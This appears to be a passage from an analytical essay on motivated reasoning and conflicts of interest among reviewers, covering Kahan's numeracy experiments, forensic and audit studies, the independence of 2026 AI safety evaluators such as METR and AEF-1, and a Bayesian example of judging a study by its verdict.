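Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 83.6% got better

Patients who used the cream were therefore almost nine percentage points less likely to improve. Kahan's team chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column labels swapped. In that version, 25.2% of users got better, compared with 16.4% of non-users, so the cream helped.

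For the remaining participants, the four numbers counted cities. The first row covered cities that had recently banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the second covered cities without a ban. The columns showed whether crime had gone up or down in the following year, and the team again swapped the labels for some participants.

If the first column is "crime increased", a supporter of gun control who glances at the table sees that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban, which seems to contradict her view. If she works out the proportions, she finds that crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without, so the cities with a ban did better. An opponent of gun control sees apparent support for his view at first glance and has no reason to look further.

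### Skill and political division

Most participants (59%) gave the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. On the skin-cream tables, liberals and conservatives did about equally well, and more numerate participants did much better. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% were right on the skin-cream tables, but only 57% were right on the gun tables.

Liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that bans went with less crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was the opposite. Among people who got three of the nine numeracy problems right, partisans whose side the correct answer favoured were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans on the other side. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their ability selectively, doing the arithmetic only when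 the shortcut gave an unwelcome answer. Edwards and Smith's students similarly searched harder for objections to unwelcome arguments.

The division between liberals and conservatives grew with numeracy because skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person. When the correct answer was welcome, high numeracy raised the chance of finding it by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals. When it was unwelcome, the increases were only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and the data were also consistent with no increase. Skilled participants weren't noticeably worse than unskilled ones on any version of the table.

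The estimate of that growth is also imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 36. Detecting a difference in the agreement effect between skilled and unskilled people takes four times as many participants as detecting an agreement effect of the same size, because the sample has to be divided once more. Only some of the 1,111 participants saw a gun table.

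The researchers were surprised that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that gun bans went with more crime. They suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work. If so, prior beliefs about guns also influenced the answers, and some of the gap between the parties may come from those beliefs rather than from group loyalty.

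### Repeating the experiment

Later studies have mostly confirmed that people read such figures more accurately when the correct answer suits their side, but they have mostly not found that this bias grows with numeracy.

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (*Cognition*, 2021), Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale and fixed their analysis in advance. Participants again tended to give answers that suited their politics, but the researchers found no good evidence for the claim by Kahan's team that numeracy strengthens this tendency.

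Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached a similar result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested a large sample, drawn to represent the US population, on gun control and four other divisive topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political identity (95% interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer suited their identity or earlier beliefs.

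Connor and colleagues changed the country and the topic, recruiting 746 people, most of them British, and labelling the figures as a test of whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalisation. Political outlook again influenced who read the table correctly, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.03 and 0.04 on two measures of outlook). Numeracy made no detectable difference to this bias.

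That null result is weak evidence by itself. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. They calculated that they could reliably detect an influence of numeracy only if it explained more of the variation in answers than the political bias they found. They had also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the subject online first, which may have changed how people approached the problem.

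Connor and colleagues list four earlier studies that they count as reproducing the original result, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 participants. But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on the effect, lists five more recent studies that didn't find it, including the three above. The larger and more carefully planned studies on the second list deserve more weight than a first estimate whose margin of error was almost as big as the estimate.

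Numeracy may even reduce bias. In *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, Hutmacher and colleagues (2021) had people evaluate studies of mask mandates in schools. Participants favoured studies that matched their attitude to masks, but the more numerate ones were less biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people were less inclined to favour either of two invented studies over the other. The data were too weak to show whether they were also less likely to favour their own side.

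A reviewer who is good with numbers will probably make fewer mistakes than one who isn't, even on unwelcome evidence, but may still make more mistakes on unwelcome evidence than on welcome evidence. Making the problem easier might reduce that difference. In a conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported that people's conclusions became significantly less biased when they saw a simplified version of the problem.

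None of these experiments compared good expert reviewers with excellent ones. One of Connor's numeracy questions is how often a fair die should show an even number in 1,000 rolls, which nearly any referee could answer. Most referees would also calculate the percentages in the skin-cream table without thinking about whether they liked the answer. A comparable test for them would be a problem with a hard inference but easy arithmetic.

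### Cities that chose their laws

The gun table has a problem because the cities decided for themselves whether to ban concealed handguns, and those that did may have differed from the rest in many ways. In the skin-cream trial, by contrast, the experimenters decided who got the cream.

If cities tend to pass a ban after an unusually violent year, crime will often fall back the next year whatever they do, so cities with a ban will show more decreases even if the ban is useless. But if cities pass bans because gangs are moving in, crime may keep rising even when a ban prevents some shootings. The same four numbers can therefore be poor evidence about a law even if they would be reasonable evidence about a cream.

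This doesn't change which answer was correct. Kahan's team asked whether cities with a ban were "more likely" to see crime fall or rise than cities without one, and the proportions are enough to answer that. But a participant who knew some statistics might have ignored the exact wording and answered the more interesting question of what bans do. This could explain some of the fall from 75% to 57% correct among the most numerate participants.

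The weakness is the same whichever way the result points, so it can't by itself explain why liberals and conservatives erred in opposite directions. It could explain the difference if people noticed the weakness only when they disliked the result. They would then be applying a sound criticism selectively, which is a different failure from getting a ratio wrong and probably more common among experts.

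Connor's immigration table avoids the problem of self-selected cities, because its text described an experiment in which one group of border officers applied the stricter policy and another didn't. Political outlook still influenced the answers, so self-selection can't fully explain partisan reading, although Connor's evidence for the bias is only moderately strong.

### Judges and lawyers

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether professional training protects people from the influence of group identity. They gave two legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In each problem, participants decided whether someone had broken a law, and the researchers varied a politically sensitive detail that should have made no difference.

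In one problem, participants had to decide whether an officer had violated a statute on disclosure by passing information to a family-counselling centre. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other.

The researchers compared people with different cultural outlooks. "Egalitarian individualists" favour equality and personal freedom, while "hierarchical communitarians" favour traditional authority and obligations to the community. In Kahan's detailed results for the public sample, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians found a violation when the centre supported abortion rights. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups' answers diverged, and 60% of egalitarian individualists found a violation.

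The judges' and lawyers' legal answers didn't follow their cultural outlooks, but the law students were nearly as divided as the public. Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to notice the features of a case that matter for deciding it. On their account, this ability keeps a judge focused on the statute even when the parties' politics are distracting.

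The judges were as divided as the public about climate change and legalising marijuana, so they weren't unusually neutral. Kahan's team concludes that professional judgement protects judges only when they reason about law.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is indirect. The researchers asked the judges how risky climate change is, but didn't give them a climate study to evaluate. Two judges can disagree about climate change because they have read different things or trust different people, and still agree about whether a particular study was well designed. The experiment shows that judges' beliefs outside law vary with their outlook, but it doesn't directly show that they would misread evidence there.

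The experiment also cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. People who easily set their politics aside may be more likely to become judges or to stay in legal practice. The law students' results fit either explanation, since they had less experience and had not yet gone through that selection. The experiment used only two problems and included fewer judges than members of the public, so it could have missed a small political bias among the judges. The finding is still valuable because the researchers tested real professionals on a task that resembled their work.

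### Research on gender bias

In 2015, Handley and colleagues asked university faculty to evaluate the abstract of a real experiment in which science professors had rated a job application lower when it had a woman's name on it. Male faculty judged the research less favorably than female faculty did, and the gap was larger in science and engineering departments than in other departments.

The gap between men's and women's judgments of the study fits identity-protective cognition. The study implied that scientists treat women unfairly, which is unwelcome to men who identify with science and have succeeded in it. But prior beliefs could produce the same gap, because women who had experienced such treatment would have found the result more plausible than men who had never noticed any. The gap also doesn't show which group judged the study badly, since the men may have been too harsh, the women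 too generous, or both.

The faculty all read the same abstract, so their ratings can't show whether its conclusion affected their judgment. The men might have been stricter about any study. The researchers addressed this in another experiment, with members of the public, who had less expertise, by adding a version of the abstract that reported no gender bias. The difference between men's and women's ratings then depended on the reported result, so general strictness is an unlikely explanation for that sample.

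### Scores from another discipline

Professional groups don't always divide in this way. In a working draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested whether reviewers trust people from their own discipline more than outsiders. The reviewers, 277 faculty members at American medical schools, judged 47 applications to a real 2017 prize competition for ideas on how computers could help solve health problems. They did not see the applicants' names.

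Each reviewer first gave an application an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of invented scores from "other reviewers", labelled either as life scientists with interests like the reviewer's own or as data science researchers. The researchers randomly set the invented scores higher or lower than the reviewer's, except when the reviewer's score was near the end of the scale. Reviewers could then change their own scores. A control group had the same chance but saw no invented scores.

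Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of cases after seeing invented scores, while nobody in the control group changed theirs. Neither the discipline the invented scores were labelled with nor whether they were higher or lower than the reviewer's own made a detectable difference.

Reviewers had reason to change their scores, since they didn't know that the other reviewers were imaginary. If two equally reliable reviewers give scores of 4 and 6, the best estimate for both is 5. But Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that outsiders' scores should often count for more. People from the same discipline tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a close colleague adds less information. Averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the error variance by three-quarters if their errors are independent, but by only three-eighths if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

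The reviewers therefore showed no favouritism towards their own discipline, but they also didn't take advantage of what outsiders might know. Their own characteristics predicted score changes better than the label did. Women changed their scores 12% more often than men, and reviewers with highly cited work changed theirs less often. Reviewers' stated confidence didn't explain these differences. The researchers had no objective measure of the applications' quality, so they couldn't tell who had changed their scores too often or too rarely.

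Scientists could still be swayed by group loyalty despite this result. Life scientists and data scientists have different expertise, but they weren't on opposite sides of a dispute about these applications, and nobody would lose friends by agreeing with a data scientist. A label that named a rival camp, such as one of the economists' schools of thought, might have mattered more.

### Which kind of expertise protects

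The judges are the best example of protection against bias, but subject knowledge can't fully explain it. Mahoney's behaviourists and Koehler's parapsychologists also knew their subjects, and both groups favoured results they agreed with.

The groups probably differed because they had to answer different kinds of questions. Judges learn a common way to interpret a statute, including which facts to ignore. A referee rating a paper's overall quality has no agreed way to weigh a small sample against a clever design, and can give more weight to whichever feature supports the answer they prefer. The larger agreement effect on Koehler's general questions fits this explanation, as does the apparent benefit of simplifying the numerical problem.

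Expertise probably protects best when a profession has a shared method for the exact question and its members have practised using it. Results from law students suggest that starting to learn the method isn't enough. This is an inference from separate experiments on different people. A direct test would ask the same experts both a narrow and a broad question about a result, and randomise whether that result threatened their group.

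If the inference is right, "expert" is too vague a label to predict whether someone will be fair. A statistician might check a gun study's percentages the same way whichever side they favoured, but excuse or condemn its choice of cities depending on the result.

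## Who hires and pays the reviewer

An experiment on forensic experts comes close to a direct test of narrow and broad questions. Researchers randomly led each expert to believe that one side or the other had hired them, and the experts answered both kinds of question about the same people.

### Four offenders, two clients

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess four sex offenders from their case files. Courts use such assessments when deciding whether an offender is too dangerous to release. The experts first took a course in two scoring instruments. Each then met a lawyer who followed a script and claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence.

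One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Several, such as whether the offender lacks remorse, require a good deal of judgement. The other, the Static-99R, has ten items, most of which an expert can score from the record, for example by counting earlier sexual offences.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave clearly higher PCL-R scores than those who thought they were working for the defence in three of the four files, by roughly 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. The gaps on the Static-99R were mostly in the same direction but smaller, roughly 0.2 to 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. With a gap of 0.3, this would happen 58% of the time, compared with 50% if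 there were no gap.

With about 50 experts on each side, a gap had to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant, so most of the Static-99R gaps could be chance. No group worked for a neutral client, so we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Each lawyer's script also included a few words about how dangerous such offenders usually are, so the scores may reflect what the lawyer said as well as who was paying.

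Murrie and colleagues claim an allegiance effect only among "some" experts. An average gap of this size could arise if many experts didn't favor the side that hired them at all and a few favored it strongly.

### Leaning without lying

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who lean towards a client believe what they report. Participants took a role on one side of a deal and valued a company, using the same information as the other side. They gave a public valuation and a private one, with a reward for accuracy. The private valuations leaned the same way as the public ones, which suggests that participants were not only trying to please the client.

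In an early experiment described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), students who played the seller's auditor privately valued the company 30% higher, on average, than students who played the buyer's auditor. Both groups stood to earn more by matching impartial experts' valuation. In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

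Much of the bias toward one's own side seems to arise while people read the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the case materials, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same incentive to win during the negotiation, but only the first had read the facts as advocates for one side.

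This fits Kunda's account of one-sided search, because the client gives the expert a question to start from. A prosecution expert may open the file wondering whether the defendant is dangerous, and a defence expert may wonder whether the case against him is exaggerated. If four of the 20 PCL-R items are borderline between 1 and 2, an expert who scores all four as 2 gets a total four points higher than one who scores them as 1, and each could defend every score under oath.

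Ruth could be in the same position if the developer pays for her review of the hacking report. She would have much more room to favor the developer when judging whether the safeguards are adequate than when judging whether the model completed task 17. This is an inference from studies of psychologists, accountants and students, none of whom were judging AI models.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

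All these experiments changed the client for an afternoon or a few days. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed who hired and paid real auditors.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to commission a yearly pollution audit and send it to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers randomly assigned 473 plants either to stay with this system or to enter a reformed one, which differed in several ways:

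- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as would be expected if they were making up numbers that would pass. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference persisted when researchers compared the same auditors under both systems, so it can't be explained by better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

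This is the best evidence that changing who hires and pays auditors can make them more accurate, but it comes from several changes made together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough alone. The bias was also probably different from the one Moore and colleagues found, since an auditor can honestly misjudge an ambiguous account but could hardly do so with an instrument reading. A technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but there is no equivalent measurement of whether an AI model is "safe enough".

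### The rules of 2026

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, because no uniform rules bind the companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that a company can gain influence over an assessor who depends on its contracts, owns its shares, receives bonuses tied to its profits or hopes to work there. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud.

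The most detailed attempt to block such influence is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist that evaluators publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which test AI models, were early adopters. The forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every frontier AI company to admit evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The letter sets five conditions for this, which cover independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. In December 2026, both the standard and the letter were voluntary.

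According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The laws left open whether the state should require embedded evaluators and what counts as an adequate audit. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend answers to both questions in November.

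Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and began giving METR employee-like access in October. METR's team has six people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, and Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture.

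OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers told NPR these agreements fell well short of the promise. Apollo's assessors, for instance, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

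These rules and commitments block some routes of influence much better than others:

| Route | What closes or narrows it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Under the letter, no reward may depend on the findings | A developer can pay a fixed fee to an evaluator it chose |
| Ownership | Under the letter, frontier AI companies may not own or govern embedded evaluators; under AEF-1, the developer under review may not control the evaluator; Anthropic wants evaluators without shares in it | Under AEF-1, evaluators need only disclose a rival company's stake |
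| Past or future jobs | AEF-1's checklist covers jobs that staff hold during the evaluation | Recent jobs, finished consulting work and pending offers |
| Editorial control | Under the letter, evaluators have full editorial control and companies may redact only on limited grounds; Anthropic and OpenAI accept that an unfavourable finding is no reason to redact | The company can still withhold the evidence behind a finding |
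| Hope of being invited back | The letter includes protection from retaliation and funding that survives an unflattering report | The developer decides whom to admit next time |

California's registry doesn't close any of these routes by itself, though it may help outsiders see who does this work. The effect of the other law depends on what its standards require. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that government approval can't fix a market in which developers choose among competing verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified agencies to rate bundles of loans. If one agency's analyst resisted giving the top rating, the bank could go to a more willing competitor.

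### Fees and second invitations

An evaluator paid a fixed fee earns the same whatever it finds, but it may still have a financial reason to write friendly reports, because its next contract may depend on this one. In a hypothetical case where a client renews the contract each year with probability *p*, the evaluator can expect *p* / (1 − *p*) further years of work. If the chance of renewal is 90% with friendly reports and 60% with harsh ones, that is nine years for a friendly evaluator and a year and a half for a harsh one. Being harsh would therefore lose the evaluator seven and a half years of fees on average.

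Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they watch their words because they hope the companies will "let us back in".

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. Donations fund METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It still depends on developers, because its work is to examine the newest models and it would lose a great deal if a developer withdrew access.

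OpenAI's first agreements with evaluators are short, which makes the next invitation especially valuable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that Apollo's team stays for four months and Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and the scope of METR's second assessment is not yet agreed. An evaluator in this position knows that OpenAI will read its first report before deciding whether to invite it back.

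In Gujarat, plants couldn't reward or punish their auditors this way because they no longer chose them. The nearest proposal for AI is for companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, but for now it pays Accenture directly. A common fund would solve only part of the problem if developers still chose which evaluators got access, because an evaluator with guaranteed pay could still fear losing that access.

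The letter's signatories also don't want evaluators to have other significant business with the company they evaluate, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's model, Claude. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales of Claude-based services, even if its evaluators' pay never changed.

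### Gaps in AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticizes these arrangements and traces the money and staff that link AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all three. He applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

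People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which lists what he considers loopholes in the standard.

The checklist's employment question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month can answer no, as can someone waiting to hear about a job there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

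AEF-1 also bars the developer under review from financially controlling the reviewer, but it doesn't expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the assessment. American heart associations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

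The employment question does have a gap, which would be easy to fix. His example is weaker as evidence of concealment, because he cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks. Readers could therefore learn about the conflict even though AEF-1's checklist hadn't required METR to reveal it. But disclosure doesn't remove the influence. If Moore and colleagues are right, an evaluator who discloses that they hope for a job can still be biased without noticing.

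The forum presents AEF-1 as a minimum, and its letter acknowledges that "far more work" is necessary. That is a fair defence of an unfinished standard, but it doesn't justify calling an evaluation independent because it meets that standard. Bak-Coleman also anticipates the reply that former employees have sold their shares or that donors have given theirs to charity. He answers that the structure matters more than intentions, and that public trust depends on whether evaluators appear independent as well as whether they are. His evidence establishes the ties but doesn't show that any of them changed a conclusion. Showing that would take an experiment like Murrie's, with AI evaluators as the participants.

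A strict ban on past ties would also exclude some qualified reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie note that some of the technical talent for assessments comes from AI companies, and that these people often can't sell their shares for some time. A reviewer who has never worked on a similar model may have no conflicts of interest but miss a flaw.

### Closeness and distance

Embedding evaluators makes the same trade-off more acute. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors primarily need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done. But he also says that auditors who get a desk and a badge go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and the staff become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this a recipe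 for "cultural capture".

In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues for close contact between reviewers and the AI companies they review. He writes that most AI research happens inside companies and that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture. Employees can also tell an evaluator what it failed to ask about.

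Whether that is worth some loss of distance depends on how much more the reviewer sees and how much it then leaves out. To use invented numbers, suppose a distant reviewer would find 40% of a company's serious safety problems and report all of them, while an embedded one would find 80%. If friendship or ambition makes the embedded reviewer keep quiet about a quarter of what it finds, the public still learns of 60% of the problems. The embedded reviewer would report fewer problems than the distant one only if it suppressed more than half of what it found. This comparison assumes that all the problems matter equally. If the unreported problems are the most embarrassing, and those are also the most dangerous, the distant reviewer may be more useful.

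An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still disagree with it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This one disagreement can't show what METR would have written if it hadn't needed Anthropic's permission for access.

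Companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, arguing that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These disclosures tell readers that evidence is missing, but readers still can't check whether the evaluator read it fairly.

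The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, an older arrangement that Bak-Coleman thinks the forum borrowed from. The government employs these inspectors and normally reassigns them within seven years. They can get to know a plant well without depending on its owner for their next job.

### Funders who expect danger

Almost all these rules guard against evaluators who are too kind to developers, but evaluators may also have reasons to be too harsh. Bak-Coleman describes many of the forum's members as part of a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. A donor who funds such work because AI looks dangerous may be less willing to fund an evaluator who keeps reporting "no serious problem". The evaluator's colleagues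 and friends may share the donor's view, and identity-protective cognition could make the evaluator more comfortable with an alarming reading of ambiguous logs than with a reassuring one.

Evaluators funded by donors worried about AI could lean toward alarm without being dishonest. In Murrie's study, defence experts' scores differed from those of the prosecution's experts, although neither side had asked them to shade a score. But the evidence that AI evaluators lean toward alarm is as indirect as the evidence that they are lenient. A donor worried about AI may care most about accurate warnings, because false alarms waste money and damage credibility. Bak-Coleman doesn't press the argument about donors himself. He regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, and mainly complains that the evaluators are too close to industry.

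The two pressures don't reliably cancel out. An evaluator that needs both a developer's permission and a worried donor's money might be too lenient about flaws that would embarrass the developer this year and too alarmed about what future models could do. Its reports would look balanced on average but still contain both kinds of error.

Under the letter's second condition, companies would embed several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. This offers some protection, but only if the viewpoints really differ. Four evaluators who share donors, former employers and friends may add little to one another's opinions, as may reviewers from the same discipline.

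## When judging the same study differently is reasonable

A reviewer can have a good reason to trust a study less because of what it found, even though rules about money and access treat a reviewer's leaning as a fault. An adult whose bathroom scale reads 12 kilograms concludes that the scale is broken without opening it.

Koehler defended the scientists he studied in much this way. Suppose a scientist thinks a hypothesis is probably true, and that good studies reach the truth more often than bad ones. A study that contradicts the hypothesis is then more likely to be a bad one, and the scientist should think less of it. Koehler concluded that the agreement effects he found might be rational, though he also gave arguments against judging science this way.

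### A surprising verdict

Suppose Ruth and Martin hold the same opinions before they read the hacking report. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to "the system is safe" and 0.7 to "the study is sound". They assume that a sound study reaches the right verdict 95% of the time, and that a flawed one gives either verdict at random. Out of 10,000 reports like this, they should expect:

| | Verdict "safe" | Verdict "not safe" |
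|---|---|---|
| Sound study, safe system | 5,985 | 315 |
| Sound study, unsafe system | 35 | 665 |
| Flawed study, safe system | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Flawed study, unsafe system | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 7,520 | 2,480 |

Ruth's copy ends with "safe". Of the 7,520 reports with that verdict, 6,020 come from sound studies, so she should now give soundness a probability of about 0.80. Martin's copy ends with "not safe", and only 980 of those 2,480 reports come from sound studies, so his figure should fall to about 0.40. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

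P(sound | "not safe") = (0.7 × 0.14) / (0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.40

A sound study has a 0.14 chance of ending with "not safe" (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), and a flawed one has a 0.5 chance.

Ruth and Martin differ by 40 percentage points about the same tests, and neither has made a mistake. If both had started with a probability of only 0.1 for safety, the pattern would reverse, and the probability of soundness would be 0.40 after "safe" and 0.80 after "not safe". An experiment that mixed optimists and pessimists would therefore find a large agreement effect even if every reviewer reasoned perfectly and none of them cared about the answer.

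The size of the gap depends on how firm the reviewer's opinion is and how much they already know about the methods. A reviewer who gives safety a probability of 0.5 should leave soundness at 0.7 whichever verdict they read. If the report describes the methods so fully that Martin is 99% sure they are sound, the two figures become 0.99 and 0.97, and the verdict hardly matters. The calculation also assumes that the 0.9 is well founded, but a reviewer's confidence in a new AI model may be little more than a hunch, whereas people have good grounds for a belief about their own weight.

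Research on ESP, the subject of Koehler's survey, is a real example. *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of recent extrasensory perception experiments* (2013) found that one large set of experiments, taken at face value, favoured ESP by about six billion to one. Most scientists would sooner suspect the experiments than accept telepathy, and the paper found a reason for suspicion, since experiments randomised by hand had larger effects than those randomised by computer. Removing the hand-randomised experiments and adding some omitted studies reduced the figure to at most 330 to one.

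The blog Slate Star Codex argues that parapsychologists produce evidence for psychic powers about as easily as other scientists produce evidence for ordinary effects. If ESP doesn't exist, common research methods can generate a steady supply of false findings, and that should reduce our trust in results we welcome too. Likewise, if a "not safe" verdict persuades Martin that hacking exercises are a poor test, he has to apply the same objection to the next "safe" report that relies on them.

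Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, complains that sceptics demand a special standard of evidence for ESP without making clear what it is. Sceptics could partly answer this complaint by stating a prior. A sceptic who put the odds against ESP at a billion to one would have to think it probable after seeing evidence that favoured it by six billion to one, if they accepted the experiments as sound.

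### Counting the prior twice

Martin also has to estimate how likely the system is to be safe. In the table, 1,665 of the 2,480 "not safe" reports concern safe systems, so his estimate should fall from 0.9 to about 0.67.

He might be tempted to go further. Having decided that the study is probably flawed, he could redo the calculation with his new figure for soundness, 0.40, in place of the original 0.7:

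0.9 × (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.288 for a safe system

0.1 × (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.068 for an unsafe system

P(safe) = 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.068) ≈ 0.81

This is wrong because the 0.40 already includes Martin's prior confidence in the system. He used that confidence to discredit the study, then lowered it too little because he considered the study unreliable. After reading the report, he should have cut the odds that the system is safe from nine to one to about two to one, but he cut them only to about four to one.

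The correct use of the 0.40 is to weight the two possibilities after reading the verdict. If the study is sound, the system has a 0.32 chance of being safe (315 of 980 reports). If it is flawed, the verdict was a coin toss, so the chance is still 0.9. The correct answer is the weighted average, 0.40 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

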